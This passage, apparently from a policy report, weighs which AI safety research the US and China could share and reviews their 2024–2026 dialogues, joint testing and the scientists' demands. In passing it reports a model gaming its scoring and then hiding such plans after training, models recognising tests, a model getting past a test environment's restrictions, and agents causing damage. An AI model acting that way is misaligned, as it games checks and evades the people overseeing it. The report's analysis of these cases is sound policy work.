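| Sensitive questions and answers | Nobody | Song and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues, Bucknall and colleagues, Knight and Singer |
| Elicitation methods | Bengio and colleagues, if taken literally; Frontier Model Forum members, among themselves | Song and colleagues, Bucknall and colleagues, Knight and Singer, RAND |
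| Detailed scores | Castro | Knight and Singer |
| A bare warning | Song and colleagues, Sheehan, Frontier Model Forum members | Nobody |

Testers would have to keep the sensitive questions secret even if no rival existed. Song and colleagues want testers to protect their materials so that developers can't game the test. To get a clean result, a developer could train its model to fail exactly those questions and leave the rest of its knowledge intact.

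It is harder to judge whether sharing a test's design is safe, because some models can now recognise tests. A published description may end up in later models' training data and could help them recognise the test. Bengio and colleagues want testers to remove clues that would give a test away, but also to report their whole set-up, and a tester can't fully do both in public. Even so, uplift studies suggest that publishing a design is tolerable. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Hong and colleagues gave beginners models from mid-2025 and found no clear overall benefit in the laboratory. Readers can judge that result because the researchers explained how they obtained it.

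Some scores are already public, including a 2025 result by Götting and colleagues in which leading models outscored experts on virology protocols. A rival learns little from a score for a model it can already use, but a score for an unreleased model would show how far ahead its developer is.

The lists disagree most sharply about elicitation, where the 2026 Singapore text dropped the previous year's caution about sharing methods. The risk of sharing a method depends on how much it adds to what a rival already knows. Anyone can now read about telling a model to think step by step, so sharing that technique tells a rival nothing new, but a new method might save them months of work.

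An American laboratory could measure this without involving China by running an uplift study with testers in place of beginners. Two teams would get the same model and published literature, but only one would also get the new method. If that team was much better at drawing out the model's dangerous abilities, or got better results on ordinary tasks, the laboratory would have good reason to keep the method secret.

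### Does alignment research make a rival's systems more useful?

In 2023, the Oxford scientists wanted advances in AI safety "shared widely". RAND objects that some of these advances serve the aims of whoever has them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, raters can reward loyalty to the Chinese Communist Party as easily as respect for freedom and equality.

The dispute is about how much a technique increases a model's capabilities for each gain in safety, and researchers have trouble measuring the two separately. Bengio and colleagues warn against "safetywashing", meaning research presented as safety work that does not make AI safer on balance. They take the term from a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, who compared models' scores on safety tests with their general capabilities and found that many of the tests largely tracked capabilities. On such a test, a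 developer could report progress on safety just by building a more capable model.

One experiment produced two findings that differ greatly in how much they would improve a rival's capabilities. According to Song and colleagues, a model looked for loopholes in the scoring of its programming work and wrote "let's hack" in its visible reasoning. Fixing the loopholes would make the model both safer and a better programmer, because it would have to solve the actual problem. But when the developer trained the model to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them. Knowing that this kind of training can backfire gives a rival no obvious new ability, but it would help the rival's engineers avoid a mistake that could leave them with a deceptive system.

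Some safety methods reduce what a model can do. Machine unlearning suppresses knowledge in a dangerous field, but it also impairs some legitimate uses. A government worried only about a rival's progress should be happy to share unlearning methods. RLHF, by contrast, has made models much more useful, so a single policy for sharing "alignment research" would be too broad.

RAND cites a few interpretability discoveries that led to more efficient models. But Bengio and colleagues doubt that interpretability methods are broadly better than simpler ones. If they are right, sharing most current interpretability work would give a rival little military or safety benefit. Both benefits could grow if the methods improve.

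It also matters whether China would make the same discoveries anyway. Jewish World Review cites a finding by Concordia AI that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. This count doesn't measure the quality of the papers. Still, if the trend continues, refusing to exchange research will keep fewer new findings from China and cause Americans to miss more Chinese ones. Sheehan thinks future breakthroughs in safety may well come from Chinese researchers.

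RAND also objects that making a technology safer may lead people to take more risks with it, which would apply even to a technique with no spillover. Better seatbelts and brakes may encourage people to drive faster. American officials once declined to give Pakistan the locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear launches, partly because they feared Pakistan would then keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness. Similarly, China's armed forces might put a somewhat safer but still unreliable model into systems where they would not have used the old one.

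The Pakistan case shows that officials took this risk seriously, but not that they were right to, since nobody saw what Pakistan would have done with the locks. A laboratory can estimate how much a safety technique adds to a model's general ability by testing the model before and after applying it, but it can't test whether a military commander will trust the improved model too much.

### Can a verification tool keep secrets?

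Verifying an agreement can mean reading one signed number from a machine or inspecting a rival's data centre in person. Supporters of verification usually mean the first. Bengio and colleagues describe confidential computing, in which hardware isolates a calculation so that even the machine's owner can't see it. The hardware can then produce an attestation, a signed statement about what it ran. The user decides whether to share the attestation, and an inspector who receives it learns only what it contains.

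This works only if neither side can tamper with the hardware, and evidence from 2025 is discouraging. That October, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they broke into computers with modern Intel chips and extracted the secret keys used to sign such statements. Someone with those keys can sign a false statement. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and a government checking its own data centres for a rival would have that access.

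If the two sides can't trust the hardware, they need backups such as spot checks, and perhaps the inspectors who worry Bucknall and colleagues. The less reliable the hardware, the more a rival has to inspect directly. People who call verification safe often assume the hardware works, while those who call it dangerous are thinking about what inspectors would have to do if it didn't.

Trust in the manufacturer is a separate problem. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, to explain alleged security risks in a chip it sold to China. American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips be able to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The episode suggests that Chinese officials would see an American monitoring tool as a possible means of spying, even if American scientists had designed it only to count operations.

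How much a check reveals also depends on the commitment being checked. Checking a limit on the size of training runs requires a count of operations. Checking a limit on how far a company lets AI do its research would require much more, because an inspector would have to find out which work was done by people and which by AI. Bengio and colleagues say that outsiders' ignorance of how developers use their models internally could hinder international agreements. They want secure ways to inform outside authorities about such use, but companies would be especially reluctant to let a foreign government see this information.

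A joint trial on older chips could settle much of this disagreement. Engineers from each country would try to make a prototype report a false total, then try to extract more information from it than the agreed number. If both kinds of attack failed for long enough, test results as well as the design would support the claim that verification is safe. A successful attack would also be useful if it came before either government relied on the tool.

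### Warnings about software flaws and stolen models

Bengio and colleagues report that new models raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. They want governments and companies to share reports of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents. But defenders and attackers can use the same warning, so whether sharing helps depends on who acts first and whether the recipient is also an attacker.

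In September 2025, Anthropic detected and blocked an attempt to use its Claude models for largely automated cyberattacks, which it later attributed to a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. A detailed warning to Beijing might have shown the attackers how Anthropic had caught them. Limiting the exchange to threats from non-state actors, which Hass and Chan discuss, avoids this problem in principle, but analysts often can't tell at first whether a state is behind an attack.

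A private warning to a Chinese company may not stay private either. Under rules from 2021, a Chinese company that learns of a flaw in one of its products has to report it to the industry ministry within two days. An American company that reported a dangerous flaw in Chinese software would therefore have to assume that the Chinese government would soon know about it too.

A safer approach is to share the repair. If the flaw is in open-source software that both countries use, the finder can tell the volunteers who maintain it, and they can release a corrected version to everyone. This may be why former American officials in the ChinaTalk poll thought work on such software feasible. Attackers can still compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't updated, and AI presumably makes that comparison faster. Research on installing repairs quickly, which Bengio and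 colleagues also recommend, is therefore a good candidate for sharing. It helps defenders and offers little to an attacker.

Records of earlier warnings would help settle the argument. For each warning, a company or government could compare how long the repair took with how soon an attack followed. If repairs usually came first, the case for sharing more detail would be strong.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest research on ways to protect model weights that would let each side keep its own defences private. One example is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Another is the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that guards secret keys. Rivals could agree on how these devices connect to an AI system while building their own. They could also develop ways for a third party to confirm, without seeing a company's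 weights, that the company protects them, much as nuclear inspectors check safeguards.

The arguments for this research depend on each country wanting the other's models to be secure. Each country should want this if the likely thief is a criminal gang, but an intelligence service that hopes to copy a rival's best model will not want to help secure it. Companies rarely disclose attempts to steal their weights, so outsiders can't tell which kind of thief is more common. Weight theft has mattered less for China so far because most of its developers publish their weights.

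### Whether to release open-weight models at all

Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed, with access only for approved users. Chinese leaders reportedly fear that the United States could use Chinese models to attack Chinese networks, just as American officials fear Chinese use of American models. China could adapt its existing pre-release reviews to restrict dangerous models. The report describes a policy direction, not a finished rule, and that direction is in some tension with China's official enthusiasm for open source.

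Bengio and colleagues treat the risks of open-weight models as a shared problem, but MacCarthy and Schonander want open-source policy left out of the talks. The two positions still overlap, since MacCarthy and Schonander also favour joint work on making open models secure. People disagree about what to do until that work succeeds. Bengio and colleagues think that the answer varies by model, and that some models might be dangerous whether or not their developers release the weights.

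Much depends on how well safeguards survive tampering, and a skilled attacker can still undo even the best unlearning fairly easily. Bengio and colleagues say some developers are about to release open models nearly as scientifically capable as closed models whose makers can't rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse.

The effect of releasing a model also depends on what is already available. The first open model that can substantially help a novice make a weapon would do far more harm than the tenth, because an attacker needs only one. Before release, a developer could retrain its model for harm and compare the result with the best open model already available. If the new model added nothing, keeping it closed would achieve little. American and Chinese developers could agree on this test without agreeing on a policy, although each would have to carry out the dangerous part of the test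 in private.

Even a perfect comparison would not settle the whole dispute. Two people could agree that releasing a model slightly raises the risk of an attack, and one might still favour the release because it stops a few companies from having sole control of powerful AI. A rule that keeps the best models closed may also make it harder for rivals to check each other's models. For example, American researchers can freely study an open Chinese model, but they would need permission to study a closed one.

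### Disagreements of fact and of aim

Some of these disputes would shrink if somebody did the experiments. Others would remain, because the parties want different things. A simple formula separates the two. Suppose that sharing a piece of research lowers the harm a country expects to suffer from unsafe AI by an amount *s*, and adds *g* to its rival's power, measured on the same scale. If the country counts a fraction *k* of the rival's gain as its own loss, it should share when

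*s* > *k* × *g*.

With *s* at 3 and *g* at 5, sharing makes sense if *k* is below 0.6. Two officials could accept every measurement of the technique and still disagree about sharing it. One who sees the relationship as a pure contest would set *k* at 1 and refuse, while one who thinks a stronger China is only a modest problem might set it at 0.3 and agree.

Experiments on elicitation and spillover would improve the estimates of *s* and *g* but do much less to change *k*, which reflects what each government thinks the relationship is for. Forecasts also matter, because someone who expects AI progress to speed up greatly, as RAND thinks possible, will value the same knowledge more highly.

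Official language gives some hint of where governments set *k*. China Focus argues that "safety" implies a common weakness while "security" implies an advantage to protect, and treats the renaming of American safety institutions as a sign that the US government has moved towards the second view. A name is weak evidence of policy, but Jewish World Review describes a matching suspicion among Chinese officials, who need to be persuaded that AI safety is not a way to hold their country back. An official with that suspicion would expect a low or even negative *s* from almost any American proposal.

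The disagreements about elicitation methods and verification tools are mostly factual, and laboratories could make progress on them without any change in foreign policy. Alignment is a mixed case because researchers can measure the spillover but not a rival's later use of the technique. The disputes over open models and cyber defence depend more on aims. For example, a government that finds a flaw in software both countries use must decide whether to have it repaired or keep it for its own spies, even if it knows exactly how quickly its rival would install the repair.

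## What was done about the areas named

In September 2025 more than 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026. The IDAIS scientists had asked for much the same thing in Beijing eighteen months earlier. An area can appear in one document after another without anyone acting on it. A government may also set up an office or a budget for an area, as Britain did for testing models, without ever working on it with a rival. Joint work between rivals is much rarer than either repeated proposals or national programmes.

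### Geneva and the two-year gap

Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI at their summit in California in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. The White House said the Americans had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions. The two governments cooperated more at the UN, where China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI that March and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one in July on helping poorer countries develop AI.

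Concordia AI credits the official Geneva talks with the leaders' statement on nuclear weapons that November. Participants in the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had already agreed on a similar principle, so that dialogue could also be credited. Concordia AI reports that the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

### The dialogue of 2026

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that he and Xi had agreed to talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent called talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements and said they could start within four to eight weeks.

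Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue at a recent round of trade talks in the United States. The ministry listed what the trade negotiators had discussed, including tariffs and an investment council, but said nothing about the content of the AI session.

Sheehan and several other American writers wanted to keep chips and trade out of safety talks. That is harder if the AI session takes place inside a trade negotiation. The arrangement may still have helped the talks start, because the trade officials were already meeting regularly.

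Xi's state visit to Washington the same week produced a firmer agreement, which the two governments describe differently.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | A new dialogue | A dialogue whose "next exchange" is still to come |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
| Subject | Shared risks, testing before release, human judgement | Risks and benefits of AI |
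| Incidents | A channel for incidents | A channel for incidents |

The Chinese wording is from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American name and date are from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The subjects are from a speech Bessent gave in November.

A smaller difference between the American and Chinese accounts is the term they use. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese texts have mostly kept "AI". In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the November summit, only Trump uses the new term.

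The word "benefits" matters more, because a session on using AI in farming would fit the Chinese description but not Bessent's. Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. Xi also wanted them to prevent misuse, so the Chinese government seems willing to discuss risk but probably wants other subjects on the agenda too.

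#### Did the November exchange take place?

On 10 November Bessent said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The talks had not yet taken place a week later.

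Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for US-China relations as a whole. Xinhua didn't mention a session of the AI dialogue in its account, and no report of one had appeared in the days after the summit.

It is therefore unclear whether the exchange took place. The lack of a report is only weak evidence that it didn't, because the September session became public only when a spokesman mentioned it afterwards. But the two governments could publicise a meeting when they wanted to. Their new Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting within a week, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

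The American government might count the presidents' own conversation as the exchange, though it was not a technical one. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimum limits on super intelligence would be good. When the interviewer asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). The next day he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

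Xiao had asked that Washington not impose new technology restrictions just before a meeting. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. Global Times reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but the meeting went ahead. The rule may have made Chinese officials less willing to hold a separate session on AI, though neither government has said so.

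#### A channel without published rules

Both governments say they agreed on the incident channel, the most specific result of the official talks. Bessent wants it to let each country alert the other quickly when one of its own models is involved in a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

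They also leave open what counts as serious. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did real damage, but the victim was an American company. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a British test environment, which might show that the model is dangerous even if nobody was hurt. Washington could treat the first case as a domestic matter, and Beijing could treat the second as only a test result. Officials could settle this by reviewing publicly known incidents and agreeing which ones would have required a call.

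Separately, according to Xinhua's list, the two armed forces want to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". An official dealing with a failing AI system might not know at first whether it was military, and therefore which line to use.

### Joint testing by safety institutes

A network of government AI institutes has done the most substantial joint technical work. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

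The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first test that month, all on the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general knowledge, its ability in several languages, and its tendency to invent answers that a supplied text did not support. Small differences in method affected the scores even among these friendly institutes, so a rival has good reason to ask how a test was run before believing the result.

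In a second exercise, in February 2025, Singapore led a test of two open-weight models in ten languages. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. They found that the strength of a model's safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. They also compared an AI model's judgments of the answers with those of human reviewers, and found the AI judge more reliable in some cases than in others. An institute that relied on an AI judge could therefore rate an unsafe model as safe.

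A third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking. The participants used public sets of tasks and concentrated on how to run such tests, because they thought the methods were still too new for anyone to rely much on the scores. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes have also jointly tested whether agents leak private data while doing realistic tasks.

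China is not a member of the network, and no Chinese organisation is on the published lists of participants, even though the second exercise included Mandarin and Cantonese. The United States is also missing from the lists for the second and third exercises. These tests are good evidence that governments can agree on methods, but those taking part were mostly allies or partners with little reason to hide things from each other.

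In late 2024, Singapore invited experts from nine Asian countries, including China, to test four models for cultural bias, among them Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. The exercise suggests that Chinese and American participants can share a testing procedure. It doesn't suggest that their governments would share one for cyberattacks, because cultural bias is an easier subject to cooperate on, since testing for it reveals nothing about weapons.

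Governments have also tested rivals' models without the developers' help. The American government examined DeepSeek's models and the British institute examined Kimi K3, which they could do because anyone can download these models. The testers get information they need, but the Chinese developers have no chance to correct mistakes and don't learn the methods unless the testers publish them.

### Money, incident records and joint papers

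Work on verifying agreements has produced more reports and prototypes than joint projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, held a grant round for hardware that could prove or enforce compliance with rules on AI. Government funding for alignment has been more visible. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund whose backers included its Canadian counterpart, Amazon and Anthropic. None of the named backers was Chinese. Like the Venice proposal, the fund pays for independent research across borders, but it is not meant to check whether rivals have kept their promises.

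The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. It lists 29 pieces of information for a report, such as how severe the harm was and who suffered it. China could adopt the same form as the United States without joining the OECD, which would at least spare officials on an incident channel from arguing about terms during an emergency.

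Joint papers are the best measured kind of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues cite figures for safety papers alone. AlShebli and colleagues (2024) studied AI research more broadly, covering more than 350,000 AI scientists and about five million papers, in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*. They found that collaboration between the two countries had grown since 2000 but was still relatively rare. Joint papers had more impact than matched papers by authors from only one of the two countries.

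That second study covers AI as a whole, so it can't show whether safety researchers cooperate more or less than others. Both studies also count a paper on biased chatbots the same as one on containing dangerous agents. Classifying authors by address is another problem, because a Chinese student at an American university counts as American. A better method would be to sort safety papers by the areas on the lists and track the share written jointly from 2023 onwards. If the lists had encouraged researchers to work together, that share should have risen most in the areas the lists recommend.

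### How the scientists' demands have fared

The table lists the main demands from the five IDAIS statements. "Partly met" means some government or company has done part of what the scientists asked, whether or not it did so because of them.

| Demand | Meeting | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of the most capable models | Oxford, Beijing, Venice | Partly met | Developers must notify the EU of the largest models, and China registers public chatbots, but the registers are separate |
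| A third of AI research spending on safety | Oxford, Beijing | Not met | No government requires it |
| International red lines | Beijing, Shanghai | Not met | The "joint guardrails" have no published content |
| Market access tied to international audits | Beijing | Not met | No international auditor has this power |
| Emergency authorities and a global plan | Venice | Partly met | The United States and China agreed on an incident channel, but there is no global plan |
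| An international body to set tripwires and press for disclosure | Venice | Not met | The UN's scientific panel on AI reviews evidence and has no such role |
| A safety case before release | Venice | Partly met | The EU's voluntary code asks developers for a safety report |
| Global funds for safety and verification | Venice | Partly met | Britain and Canada support a shared alignment fund, with no Chinese backer |
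| Legally binding cyber thresholds | London | Not met | The White House accord is voluntary |
| Early access for trusted defenders | London | Partly met | Anthropic gave 150 organisations access to Mythos, none of them Chinese |
| Sharing signs of AI-enabled attacks | London | Partly met | The incident channel might carry them, but nobody has reported an exchange |
| National capacity to test for dangerous abilities | London | Partly met | American and British institutes do this, while a Chinese official says China lacks regular professional testing of safeguards |

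None of the twelve demands has been fully met. Most of those partly met are things that one government or company can do on its own. Most of those not met at all need either an authority that both the US and Chinese governments would obey, or a limit on companies that neither government has been willing to set.

Some of these verdicts could reasonably be harsher. The incident channel accounts for two of the partial successes, and a strict reader wouldn't count either until somebody had used the channel. The EU also accounts for two, although it is not one of the main rivals. Where the demands require something from both the United States and China, the only results are an announced channel and at most two rounds of talks.

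### Did the lists cause any of this?

In several cases, the action came before the list that proposed it. The safety institutes ran their first joint test in November 2024, five months before the scientists met in Singapore to work on their list. Anthropic restricted Mythos and gave defenders early access before the London group recommended doing so. China became the main foreign partner of American safety researchers six years before the first IDAIS meeting. The lists can't have caused any of this, although they may have helped sustain it. Bucknall and colleagues chose some of their areas partly because cooperation had already begun there, so a match between their paper and later practice is to be expected.

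It is harder to tell whether the proposals influenced the official dialogue, because some of them came before it. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official talks to resume, and in Munich in February, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Chan proposed a hotline in January, and the governments agreed on an incident channel in September. But the news about Mythos in April could have prompted Bessent's concern about non-state actors without think tanks, and the attack on Hugging Face in July gave both governments another reason to want a channel.

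One sign of influence would be an agreement containing details that officials probably would not have thought of themselves. Qi proposed a short template for describing an anomaly, Xiao named contact points in each agency, and Kahl a common list of failure types. The public announcements contain none of these, only the most general version of an idea that appears in many lists and that governments already knew from nuclear hotlines. The details might appear later, when officials write the channel's rules. If Qi's template appeared there, it would be especially good evidence of influence.

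Influence can also work without leaving such traces. An official who has heard the same proposal from both Chinese and American scholars may accept it more quickly when an emergency makes it useful. Tsinghua's CISS does research for the Chinese foreign ministry, so its ideas could reach the government. But the September session took place under the commerce ministry's trade talks, and Bessent runs the Treasury, whose officials have been much less involved in these dialogues than diplomats and defence specialists.

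Between May and November, Treasury Secretary Bessent's description of the talks shifted from non-state actors to testing before release, human judgement and warnings about incidents, which is much closer to what the lists recommend. The summer's failures, in which models escaped from tests without help from terrorists, could explain the change just as well as the lists could. News of those failures alone would have given him reason to add all three subjects.
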